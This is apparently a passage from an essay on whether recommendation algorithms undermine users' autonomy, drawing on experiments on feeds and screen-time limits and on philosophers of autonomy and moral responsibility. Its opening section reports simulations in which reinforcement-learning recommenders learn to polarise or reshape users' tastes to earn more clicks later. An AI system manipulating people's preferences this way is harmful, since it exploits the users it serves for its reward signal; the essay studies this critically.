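So far the recommender has only learned what Ruth already responds to. It might also learn to change what she responds to, if that brought more clicks in the long run. Suppose it can show her one of two videos. Video A suits her present taste and leaves it unchanged. Video B suits her slightly less, so it is expected to get fewer clicks now, but it changes her taste so that she is expected to click more later.

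| | Clicks now | Clicks later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Video B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that counts only the present picks A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A system that counts both steps equally picks B, because 1.3 is more than 1.0. Many systems give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. If a later click is worth g times as much as a click now, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5g and B is worth 0.4 + 0.9g. B is then better whenever g is above 0.25, so a system would choose A only if it gave later clicks very little weight.

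Software can find this out by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns which earn the most reward over time. It might show A to some users and B to others, record more clicks from the second group the following week, and then show B more often. It needs only the click data to do this, not a concept of taste or a plan to change anyone's.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the change is bad for Ruth. B might be a video that makes her anxious about her weight, so that she starts watching diet clips every night, or a video about Vietnamese cooking that gives her a lifelong pleasure. Brusseau (2025), in *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms*, sees a kind of freedom in recommenders that promote unfamiliar interests rather than more of what people already like. Parents look ahead too. A father who keeps serving broccoli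 accepts worse dinners now so that his daughter will later eat vegetables. He is changing her taste on purpose, and most people approve because he is doing it for her health.

Researchers have shown in simulations that recommenders can learn this strategy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans simulated a system that recommended political content. It learned to polarise users early on because this made its later recommendations succeed more reliably, a problem they called "user tampering". In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues studied recommenders' incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They proposed that designers estimate such shifts before releasing a system, and penalise it for moving users too far from how their tastes would have developed anyway. In their simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided the manipulative strategy and still got a good deal of engagement.

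These results come from an early stage of the research, and the simulated users changed their tastes according to rules that the researchers had written. The simulations show what a learning system would do if people's tastes could shift predictably. They are not evidence that people's tastes do shift that way, or that a company's system has detected such shifts.

Mbioh's *Beyond Possessive Agency* makes a much stronger claim about real platforms. Mbioh writes that TikTok and YouTube use reinforcement learning among other techniques, and suggests that they can approach more than 90% accuracy in predicting measures such as watch time. Mbioh argues that at that level it becomes hard to separate what the user wants from what the platform directs her to do. The figure deserves caution because Mbioh explains it by saying that random differences between people cancel out across millions of users,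 which makes averages predictable but not individuals. A platform could predict that 30 viewers in 100 will finish a clip without being able to predict whether Ruth will be one of them. Accurate prediction also isn't the same as control, since forecasters can predict the weather without controlling it.

No published study appears to have shown that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users' tastes because doing so brings more clicks later. The X experiment comes closest in one respect, since people who switched to the algorithmic feed followed new accounts and shifted some of their opinions. But this may have been a side effect of choosing posts for their immediate appeal. The short-video platform's bedtime campaign led to weeks of extra use, but Luo and colleagues think the system had found an existing taste for celebrities in some users. To distinguish finding a taste from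 creating one, researchers would have to measure what people like before and after they use a system that counts later clicks, and compare the change with that under a system that doesn't. Companies could run this test, but outsiders can't easily do so.

A company could also end up with a feed that changes people's tastes without using reinforcement learning. Suppose its engineers try two versions of an ordinary ranking system for three months and keep the one with the higher total use. If one version happens to give people a taste for ever more extreme eating challenges, it may win for that reason. Even if both versions rank items only by their immediate effect on use, the three-month test would favor the one that changes tastes in ways that increase later use.

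### Arguing with a grandmother

When Ruth's grandmother says that nobody should eat after eight in the evening, Ruth can ask why, show her an article that contradicts the rule, or point out that her grandmother eats biscuits at ten. Her grandmother may give a reason, change her mind or lose her temper, but each time she is responding to Ruth. She also has to live with the results if Ruth goes to bed hungry and cross. This makes her answerable for her influence, which means that the people it affects can challenge her and are owed some explanation.

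Groups can be answerable too. If a family tires of Sunday roasts, its members can talk it over and have soup instead, even if nobody designed the custom. They can do this partly because they all know what the custom is. Ruth and her neighbours could not easily do the same with their delivery app, because each of them sees a different list. If the app shows her burgers and the woman next door salads, neither can tell from her own screen what the rule is or whether it treats them fairly. Personalisation might seem to respect people's differences, but it also makes it harder for them to object as a group.

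*Power to Nudge*, an article about governments, calls the underlying worry "alien control", which one party has over a person if it can influence her life and she doesn't control that power. Governments that nudge can at least face voters, a free press and the courts. Ruth has no vote at the delivery company, and though she can stop using the app, that doesn't give her a say. The company wouldn't learn from her leaving what she objected to.

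The contrast is less sharp in practice. Companies sometimes respond when enough people complain. Facebook at first defended its experiment on emotions, but after months of protest its chief technology officer admitted that the company had handled the study badly and announced a stricter review of such research. Users can also re-sort a list or tell an app that they aren't interested in something, although one young woman in the British interviews on eating disorders found that this did little. And some communities can't explain their own customs, as the taboos on Yasawa show.

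Even so, answerability seems to be the most important of the proposed differences, because it affects how much the others matter. A grandmother's hidden motives and close knowledge of Ruth are easier to accept when Ruth can confront her about them. Answerability doesn't depend on whether the influence comes from a person or a machine. If a company explained each ranking, let users set a goal such as eating less fast food, and gave them some say over the rules, users might find its recommendations easier to challenge than the advice of many grandmothers.

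### Where communities do worse

Grandmothers in philosophical examples are usually kind, and it is unfair to compare the worst recommenders with the best families. Many customs serve the people already in charge, such as the custom in some households that women eat after men. In Komodo, people said that a mother who gave her young child fish was disobeying her own mother, so even a sensible question about diet became a kind of disloyalty. Ruth can ignore an app's suggestions without facing the sulking, gossip or threats of silence that a family or community might use to pressure her.

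Communities can also be much harder to leave. Ruth can delete a delivery app in a few seconds, while a person who leaves a strict religious community may lose her parents, her friends and sometimes her job. Giving up a video app is harder if all one's friends talk about what they saw there, but then much of the pressure comes from the friends.

Recommenders can also show people lives that their communities keep from them. A girl whose family expects her to marry at eighteen might watch a clip of a woman training as a pilot, and then find a dozen similar clips in her feed. Her family would never have introduced her to these women, and she might not have known to search for them. Susser and colleagues write that social contexts can push people into stereotyped roles, though they also teach people what independent decisions are and give them options to choose from. By that standard, a feed that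 gives the girl new options has supported her autonomy in a way her family did not. Raz's view that autonomy requires an adequate range of options would support this too.

The same process that produced this good effect also brings dieting videos to people with anorexia. The system responds to what a viewer watches, and it would have shown the girl wedding dresses just as readily if she had lingered over those. She is lucky that her curiosity led somewhere useful. But people who grow up in generous families are lucky too, so here again the difference between an algorithm and a community is smaller than it first appears.

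A recommender may resemble a salesman on commission more closely than it resembles friends and family, as its defenders tend to say, or a hypnotist, as its critics do. The salesman learns what his customers like, adjusts his pitch as he talks, and offers whatever tends to sell. Such salesmen have been around for a long time, so in this sense the continuity reply is right that the influence is old. But people have never trusted a salesman the way they trust a relative, because they know how he earns his living. Ruth could treat her feed with the same caution, but that is harder to remember when, as Susser and colleagues point out, an advertisement can appear while she is chatting with her friends.

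## Do recommendation algorithms make their users less autonomous?

People deal with pushy salesmen without losing control of their lives, so a recommender that works like one doesn't necessarily make its users less autonomous. In 2025 the philosophers Joris Graff and Etienne Brown each argued that today's recommenders threaten autonomy, or something close to it, though Brown also thinks a feed can help people understand themselves. Both arguments rest partly on factual claims about users, and experiments on screen time and ranking have tested some of those claims.

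### An avoidable risk

Graff holds that an influence is wrongful if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained from it. The wrong is "pro tanto", meaning that a strong enough opposing consideration could outweigh it. A critic who uses this test doesn't have to prove that a company intended harm or that any given user suffered it. A platform can't avoid ranking altogether, so "could have refrained" presumably means that it could have ranked in a less risky way.

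Graff treats autonomy as a feature of a whole life and a matter of degree, and sets two conditions for it. The first is that a person can act for good reasons often enough. If a dentist could cure her toothache, she has a good reason to go, whether or not she realises it. If the dentist bribed his way through dental school, she may wrongly think she has a good reason to see him. An autonomous person's motives must match her good reasons fairly often.

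The second condition is coherence, which means a person's decisions fit reasonably well with her wider commitments and plans. Alice, the woman in Graff's example who buys concert tickets after scrolling past photos of her friends at parties, had meant to spend her evenings learning French. A concert is a good way to spend an evening, and one missed lesson hardly matters. But if her feed tempts her out again and again, how she spends her evenings will no longer depend on anything she decided.

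A feed can undermine each condition either by creating a situation that even a capable person couldn't handle or by weakening the person's abilities. The table gives an example of each from food or belief.

| | Acting for good reasons | Coherence with one's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **The situation** | Ruth buys a juice cleanse because a video falsely claims that it removes toxins | An app shows Ruth a burger when she is at her most tired, and she drops her resolution |
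| **The person's abilities** | A voter used to short clips can't concentrate long enough to compare two candidates' policies | After many failed resolutions, Ruth decides that she has no willpower and stops making them |

Graff admits that the categories overlap, since a person who repeatedly fails to act on her plans may also lose the ability to make them.

Graff expects feeds to cause such failures because companies train them to increase clicks and time spent, and a click counts the same whether or not the user had a good reason for it. The systems also use signals such as cursor movements and scrolling, which may reveal a passing mood. The feed may have caused that mood, as Alice's does when it makes her feel left out, or she may already have been in it.

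Graff adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle to show why this matters even when the feed offers someone a good reason. After long thought, a man decides to give a limited sum to the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the man is likely to give to famine relief instead. Relieving a famine is an excellent reason to give, but Graff thinks the acquaintance has made it harder for the man to act on his own decision.

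Someone might reply that the man has learned how bad the famine is. Graff accepts that autonomous people change their commitments when they learn something new, so the man's autonomy depends on whether he gained an insight or was only upset. How he feels about the decision a week later would be some evidence, since people may feel alienated from a decision that appealed to them only because of a mood.

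Social media companies, unlike the acquaintance, don't know their users' commitments, but Graff answers that they don't need to. A system that plays on any mood that increases clicks will sometimes push people away from their plans, and a company can foresee this without knowing those plans.

Graff's account of the remedies is less convincing. Graff argues that because a trained network has no concept of a good reason, platforms can protect users' responsiveness to reasons only by having human moderators filter the results, and that moderators would miss each user's personal weaknesses. But platforms can also change the ranking, as Piccardi's team did when it moved hostile posts down X's feed. A hostility score is a poor substitute for judging whether a post gives people good reasons, but it shows that ranking can use more than clicks.

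### Autonomous compared with what?

The philosophers Nys and Engelen object that arguments like Graff's assume people would act autonomously without the influence, but often they wouldn't. If Ruth had left her phone in her bag, the smell of vinegar might have drawn her into a chip shop.

Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so the argument requires only that feeds damage it more than the ordinary distractions of life do. Graff also doesn't have to show that a feed undermined any particular choice, because the charge is about risk. If a landlord exposes a tenant to asbestos, we know he put her at undue risk without having to prove that it caused her cancer, or even that she developed cancer.

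The argument lacks the kind of evidence that shows asbestos is dangerous, which comes from comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not. Equivalent evidence about feeds would show that people act on their reasons and plans less often when they use feeds. Graff calls the examples "mostly illustrative" and leaves a thorough overview of the evidence to future work. Graff does cite research linking heavy social media use to attention problems and worse memory, but describes the findings on self-esteem as "somewhat inconclusive".

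Graff expects extra risk from algorithms mainly because they target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday interactions do not. But relatives and salesmen also target individual weaknesses, and the small effects in most feed experiments give limited support to the idea that algorithms do so better.

### Six readings of a twelve-second view

Brown writes about authenticity, or being true to oneself, which many philosophers treat as part of autonomy. One dimension of authenticity is what Brown calls volitional alignment, which a person has when she endorses the desires she acts on. This is Harry Frankfurt's idea of wanting to want something. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every morning, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

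Brown argues that a recommender can't detect this kind of conflict because it relies mainly on behaviour. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of buying another pack. Brown lists six possible explanations for the twelve-second view described earlier. In the table, Ruth has skipped the lentil stew and stopped at the cheese fries.

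| What happened in the twelve seconds | What Ruth would want next |
|---|---|
| She enjoys videos like the fries | More fries |
| The fries caught her eye, but she has no preference between the two kinds | Either |
| The fries caught her eye, but she thinks such videos waste her time | More stews |
| The fries caught her eye, but she thinks both kinds waste her time | Something else |
| She stopped scrolling because someone was talking to her | Unknown |
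| She hated the video and watched it anyway | No more fries |

Whatever the explanation, the app will probably show Ruth more fries, which is clearly right only in the first case. But the six cases needn't be equally common, and apps record thousands of views. Interruptions happen more or less at random, so their effect averages out, whereas the effect of conflicts between a craving and a resolution does not. If Ruth stops for cheese fries every evening and always regrets it, more data will only strengthen the app's prediction.

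Companies can also ask users about their recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a short video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta's engineers then trained a model on the survey answers, and agreement rose to 63.2%. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

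The first figure supports Brown's complaint about behavioural signals. The improvement counts against the stronger claim that companies can't infer preferences from those signals, because the new model relies largely on the old system's predictions of what users will do. It seems that a company with enough survey answers to interpret behaviour can learn a good deal from it about what people say they like. But the survey asked about interests, which are first-order desires. Ruth could truthfully give the cheese fries five out of five and still wish the app would stop showing them to her.

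### What a feed can teach people about themselves

Brown also thinks that recommenders can support authenticity by helping people understand themselves, which they need to do before they can act on what they care about. People often learn about themselves from others. A mother might ask her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. An app can't give this kind of advice, but it has records of behaviour that people may never mention to their families.

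Brown's main example is an invented man called Hao, who is bisexual and has been with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men no longer plays much part in his life. He notices that much of his feed seems to be for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like one of them, and decides to explore that side of himself. Similarly, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters.

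Farah, another invented user, draws the wrong conclusion from her feed. She grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. When her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, she decides she must be behaving like one and sees less of her relatives. But the recommender may have chosen the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she doesn't have. Hao's inference could be wrong in the same way. Ruth could make a similar mistake if she decides from a feed full of burgers that she is a hopeless case, when the app shows burgers to most people on her street on weekday evenings.

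Casey Doyle has a more basic objection to learning about oneself from algorithms. Amazon's Halo, a wristband, estimated its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. Doyle thinks something has gone wrong if she announces that she is angry based on the band's estimate, even if the estimate is right. Such software generalises from data about groups of people, while it is up to her what she believes, wants and intends. Doyle compares her to a defendant whom a court judges by statistics about similar people, and who feels entitled to be treated as an exception. According to Parami University's *Dr. Doyle publishes study in the European Journal of Philosophy*, Doyle uses these grounds to defend agentialism, the view that people have special authority over their own minds because they make them up themselves.

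Brown replies that Doyle's objection covers only pure deference, and that Hao and House didn't defer, since their feeds prompted questions that they had to answer for themselves. Brown adds that it is often rational to learn from statistics about similar people, for instance when deciding whether to have a child. This seems right, but Farah also thought for herself, and she still went wrong because she had a false explanation of her feed and no way to check it.

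Philosophers disagree about how much that kind of opacity matters. Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people can keep their agency while relying on guidance they can't inspect, and draws a parallel with decisions that people make socially. That may be true when Ruth wants a good soup, since she can taste it. It is harder to apply to Farah, who treats the feed as evidence about her character rather than as guidance. *Track Thyself?* (2024) is more pessimistic than Brown and argues that the self-knowledge people get from profiling and recommenders typically impedes critical engagement. The evidence so far for Brown's hopeful claim is mostly stories like House's. Research on how users explain their feeds to themselves suggests that they often get it wrong.

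### Time that people would rather not have spent

The clearest evidence that people use apps against their own wishes concerns how much time they spend on them. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits that took effect the next day, and most of them couldn't immediately override those limits.

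Participants who were offered a way to limit their use of six phone apps spent an average of 22 minutes a day less on them over 12 weeks than those who were not, a 16% reduction. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that actually restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. People who expected to use the apps only as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for this.

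The researchers also randomly offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next three weeks. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes because the model includes habit. Using the apps more today makes them more attractive tomorrow, so small lapses add up. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger figures. Participants were not typical Americans, and the surveys guided them through setting limits to match the use they considered ideal.

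These results fit Brown's argument well. Many participants resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But the experiment measured time on apps, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from recommenders. Web browsers don't have a feed, and people can waste an evening on a chronological feed too. In the Meta experiment, users with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, so ranking by prediction probably increases the time people spend there. Nobody asked these users whether they would have regretted spending that extra time.

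Overuse does not mean that people would be better off without the apps. A person can watch more cooking videos than she would like and still be glad that they exist. *Digital addiction*, a later review by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems on social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year in lost welfare, and cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users.

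### What people engage with and what they ask for

Twitter allows a more direct comparison between what people do and what they say they want. Users surveyed by Milli and colleagues preferred the algorithm's tweets to recent ones from accounts they followed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

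The researchers then simulated a feed based on what each user said they wanted to see. For each user, they took about twenty tweets, scored each one 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the other side. It had fewer attacks on the user's own side than Twitter's selection did, and about as many on the other side.

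There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, because the pool had only twenty tweets, about half of them picked by the algorithm. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed was much less hostile and didn't increase users' exposure to their own side. Platforms could probably do even better with a larger pool.

The first simulated feed shows that Graff's two conditions can conflict. A feed that follows users' stated wishes may fit their commitments closely while showing them fewer reasons to reconsider those commitments. If Ruth resolved to live on juice and her video app helped her by hiding videos that advised against it, her choices would be coherent but badly informed.

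In newer research, users rank their own feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave 250 American users of X sliders for 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model judged which values each post expressed, and the sliders moved posts up or down accordingly. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by their sliders and one by X, and had to say which was theirs. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time and those who had moved more than one 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. So participants could recognise the effect of their choices, but only some of the time.

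The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when they are unrelated. They conclude from the average of 0.06 that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The average doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because a randomly shuffled feed would also score about 0, and people open X for news and jokes as well as for their values. The main test was whether people could recognise their feed, which doesn't show whether they would enjoy it or still be using it a month later.

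The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues lasted long enough to study that, but researchers chose the criteria for ranking posts. The kinder feed they tested may not be one that users would have designed for themselves.

### Controls and explanations in practice

Users are generally more satisfied when they can control their recommendations, even if the recommendations become less accurate, according to research summarised in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026). But many users ignore these controls. Brown reports that they often don't see the value in using them, so most people's experience of recommendation remains passive. Switching to a chronological feed on X takes one tap, but only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier's experiment were using that feed before it began.

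Whether people use time limits depends heavily on how the limits are presented. Allcott and colleagues write that most major platforms and devices offer them but that people rarely use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. When the researchers' surveys walked people through the process, 89% set limits. Low use of a control is therefore weak evidence that people don't want it, and the fact that Ruth hasn't touched her app's filters doesn't prove that she is happy with burgers.

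Most built-in limits also let people override them immediately, which makes them easy to ignore. A limit that nobody can override may cause regret and lead people to abandon the tool. Allcott and colleagues tested limits that participants could extend only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait may be enough for people to decide as they would have in advance. The researchers say the right length of delay is still an open question.

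Even a prominent control is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* points out that sliders and filters assume users can specify what they want, but some know only that their feed feels wrong. Some people who could move all 19 value sliders complained of having too many options. Brown mentions software that would let users discuss their feed in ordinary language, which might help, but also sees a danger in too much control. If House had been able to specify everything she saw, she might never have come across the recommendations that made her think.

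Explanations could help users judge whether a recommendation fits their reasons. Facebook has a feature called "Why am I seeing this ad?". In an example from its parent company, Meta, a user who sees an advertisement for bath bombs learns that she has interacted with posts about haircare and visited websites about personal care. Graff thinks that such information would help people consider whether they have a good reason to buy, but notes that it is very incomplete. It doesn't explain why the advertisement appeared at that moment, which matters a great deal if the moment was chosen to catch her in a low mood.

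Brown wants explanations to specify how users are similar. "People like you watched this" might refer to Farah's neighbours or to people with her viewing history, and she needs to know which. Specifying this is technically difficult with large models, and users may not want to read much. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), a study of Facebook's recommendations, respondents wanted explanations on request instead of by default, and one worried that too much information would get in the way.

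An explanation may also not help a person keep a resolution. If the app told Ruth that the burger was at the top of her list because she usually orders one at this time, she would understand the ranking but might still order the burger.

### Who is most exposed

A recommender that predicts behaviour does the least harm to people who are content with how they behave. An app that lists burgers first is useful to Ruth's neighbour Ben, who looks forward to his Friday burger. In Allcott and colleagues' baseline survey, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

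The model's estimates also vary widely from person to person. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Those 13% account for more than a quarter of the 48-minute average. An average effect on autonomy would be misleading in the same way, because it would describe neither the people who use these apps about as much as they intend to nor those who use them for far longer.

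People who don't know that they have a problem are harder to help, because a limit works only if someone sets it. This lack of awareness seems modest for most adults. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use.

Teenagers may be at greater risk, but the experiment couldn't test this because its youngest participants were 18. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may form habits more easily and may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. If so, comparing what a fourteen-year-old does with what she wants on reflection will miss part of the risk. The larger concern would be Graff's, that a feed might affect which commitments she forms. People with eating disorders are probably also at greater risk, because their illness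 can hold their attention on videos they know are bad for them.

There is good evidence that many people spend more time on apps than they want to, but no comparable evidence that feeds make people eat or believe things they would reject on reflection. The Twitter survey asked people which tweets they wanted to see, not whether they endorsed the opinions they formed from them. Someone whose view of immigration shifted after two months on X might think they had become better informed.

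### When a recommender adds to agency

A recommender can also make its users more autonomous by showing them options they would have wanted but didn't know about, or by prompting them to ask something about themselves, as in House's case. It might also help them keep their resolutions, as the time limits did. Those limits took effect the following day, so participants chose them ahead of the temptation.

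A delivery app could use the same method. Brown suggests that platforms tell users what pattern they have found and ask whether they want more of it. On a Sunday afternoon, Ruth's app might tell her that she has ordered burgers on most weeknights this month and ask whether she wants to see more burger restaurants or fewer. If she chose fewer, the app would list the soup first on Thursday, when she was tired and would otherwise have tapped on the burger. It would steer her as firmly as it does now, but towards something she had decided.

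It could still get this wrong. Ruth may be too strict with herself on Sundays, and by Thursday she may have a good reason to want a burger, such as a dreadful day and a friend coming round. She would need an easy way to change the setting, perhaps with a two-minute wait.

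## Who is responsible for choices made under such influence?

Ruth's delivery app has no such setting, so on Thursday the burger restaurant is listed first as usual, and she orders from it. If a doctor tells her ten years later that her arteries are narrowing, her sister may blame her, a campaigner may blame the app, and a politician may ask why taxpayers should pay for her treatment. All three may use the word "responsible", but with different meanings.

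### Blame, costs and duties

Holding Ruth responsible can mean blaming her for doing something wrong or foolish. It can also mean making her bear the costs, such as the price of her heart medicine, or saying she has a duty to improve matters from now on. People are often responsible in one of these ways but not the others. A father pays for a jar his toddler breaks in a supermarket, though he did nothing wrong. A careless driver deserves blame, but an insurer pays for the damage. A nurse has a duty to care for patients whose illnesses she didn't cause.

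In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon separates blame for a choice from the burden of its consequences. A choice reveals something about the person who made it, so others may criticise her for it. Whether she must also live with the consequences depends on whether she had a good enough opportunity to avoid them. Someone could therefore think Ruth foolish and still want the health service to treat her for free.

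People arguing about feeds often move from one sense of "responsible" to another without giving a reason. For example, "She chose the burger, so she should pay for her own pills, so the company needn't change anything" draws two conclusions, and her choice of the burger doesn't by itself support either.

### Resentment and excuses

P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the most influential modern account of blame. His son, Galen Strawson, uses a regress argument to deny that anybody is ultimately responsible. P. F. Strawson thought that people who argue this way look for the basis of blame in the wrong place. A stranger who treads on Ruth's hand by accident may hurt her as much as one who does it out of contempt, but she will resent only the second. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good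 or ill will people show one another, and human relationships would hardly be recognisable without them.

People give up resentment for two kinds of reason. If a stranger steps on a woman's hand, he may have an excuse, because he didn't see it or somebody pushed him. She will still treat him as a person who could wrong her on another occasion. Or he may be a small child, or severely mentally ill, in which case she takes what P. F. Strawson calls the objective attitude and thinks about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson argues that nobody stops resenting a person on learning that all events have causes. Galen Strawson replies that the strength of these feelings doesn't show that anyone deserves them, since people may resent one another because they believe in ultimate responsibility.

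On P. F. Strawson's account, "the algorithm made me do it" is a weak excuse for the burger, because Ruth knew what she was ordering and nothing forced her to order it. A friend might still go easier on her after hearing that she had been up since five and that the burger was the first thing on the screen. If she had tried a juice cleanse because of a video's false claim that it removes toxins, her ignorance would be a better excuse. Ruth's resolution was a promise to herself, so it is not obvious that anyone else has much to resent.

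Exempting users from all responsibility has a drawback. A campaigner who describes them as helpless takes much the same objective attitude towards them as an engineer who treats them as behaviour to predict. That attitude is right towards the software itself, because there is no point in resenting a formula that someone can change. Companies are a harder case because philosophers dispute whether a company can have ill will. But its managers can certainly be indifferent to a harm they have been told about.

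John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more exact test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask about the mechanism that actually produced an action, meaning the kind of process in the person, such as deliberation, habit or a brain implant. The person is responsible if the mechanism meets two conditions.

1. It is moderately responsive to reasons. It can recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, some of them moral, and in at least one possible situation it would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.
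2. It is the person's own. She has come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and who is a fair target for reactions such as resentment, and she has good evidence for this view of herself.

Ruth's tired scrolling probably passes Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons, since she can see reasons to choose soup and a food poisoning scandal would still put her off the burger. She doesn't have to respond to every good reason, because Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any.

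Alfred Mele objects with the case of Fred, who has agoraphobia and hasn't left his house for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run outside if the house were on fire. Under the first condition, he responds to reasons well enough to be responsible for missing the wedding, which seems harsh. A teenager with anorexia who can't stop watching diet videos, but would drop her phone if the kitchen caught fire, is in much the same position. Responsibility seems instead to come in degrees, and to shrink as people find it harder to act on reasons they recognize.

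### From a manipulated killer to an ordinary one

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, first published in full in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), challenges all such tests of responsibility. In each case a man called Plum kills White for personal gain. He weighs his reasons, his desire is not irresistible, he approves of his own motive, and he would have held back if his reasons had been different enough. He therefore meets Harry Frankfurt's condition and the first of Fischer and Ravizza's. The cases differ only in how he came to reason selfishly.

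| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his mental states directly, by a radio-like device |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His household and community trained him rigorously before he was old enough to resist |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine every event |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did. If everything has such causes, ordinary wrongdoers are in Plum's position. Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong,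 regardless of whether the blame does any good.

Defenders of the continuity reply start from ordinary upbringing, which supposedly excuses nobody, and conclude that a feed excuses nobody either, because it influences people in the same way. Pereboom uses the same line of cases but starts from the neuroscientists and concludes that upbringing excuses everybody. Both arguments assume that neighbouring cases are alike, and that assumption can't settle which case to start from.

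Michael McKenna, who thinks responsibility is compatible with causal determination, starts from Case 4, the ordinary case. He argues that it isn't obvious that Plum is free of blame there, and that if the cases really are alike, it isn't obvious in Case 1 either. This reply commits him to accepting that a man under radio control might deserve blame. Pereboom answers that people judge Case 4 without thinking about the hidden causes, and that the neuroscientists in Case 1 merely make such causes vivid.

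Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. Some hold that the constant interference in Case 1 destroys Plum's agency, so that he hardly acts at all. Pereboom later rewrote the case so that the scientists intervene less. Others hold that Plum has an excuse because another agent is using him. Pereboom replies that Plum would have just as good an excuse if a machine that formed by chance took the scientists' place. If he is right, a user could have an excuse for a choice shaped by a feed even if nobody at the company intended the effect.

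Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) distinguish manipulation from an ordinary upbringing in a way that applies more directly to recommenders. They take the source of an action to be the cause whose link to the action holds most reliably as circumstances change. Neuroscientists who wanted White dead would keep adjusting Plum's brain until he killed her, so the killing depends more reliably on their aim than on his deliberation. In an ordinary childhood, no one controls a person's later actions in this way.

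A recommender adjusts to Ruth, offering pizza when she ignores the burger. But it is designed to get an order of some kind, and she can still order the soup or put the phone down. The experiments on menus and feeds changed only a small share of people's choices. So by Deery and Nahmias's test, Ruth is normally the source of her choice of dinner.

Upbringing can excuse people. P. F. Strawson lists an unusually unfortunate childhood among the things that can lead people to suspend resentment, and Susan Wolf thinks JoJo, the tyrant's son in her example, is not responsible for his actions because of his upbringing. Whether a feed excuses someone likewise depends on how it affected her ability to see and act on reasons. A feed probably makes most adults a little less blameworthy, but it could make a child much less blameworthy if her idea of a normal body came mostly from it.

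Whether Ruth has an excuse doesn't settle whether the company is at fault. A burglar is fully to blame for a theft even if the caretaker who left the door open is also to blame. Despite his scepticism, Pereboom would still have people restrain Plum, on the same grounds on which they quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, and ask wrongdoers to change and to repair the harm. A delivery company could therefore have a duty to alter its ranking even if nobody ever deserved blame.

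### Who should pay for a poor diet?

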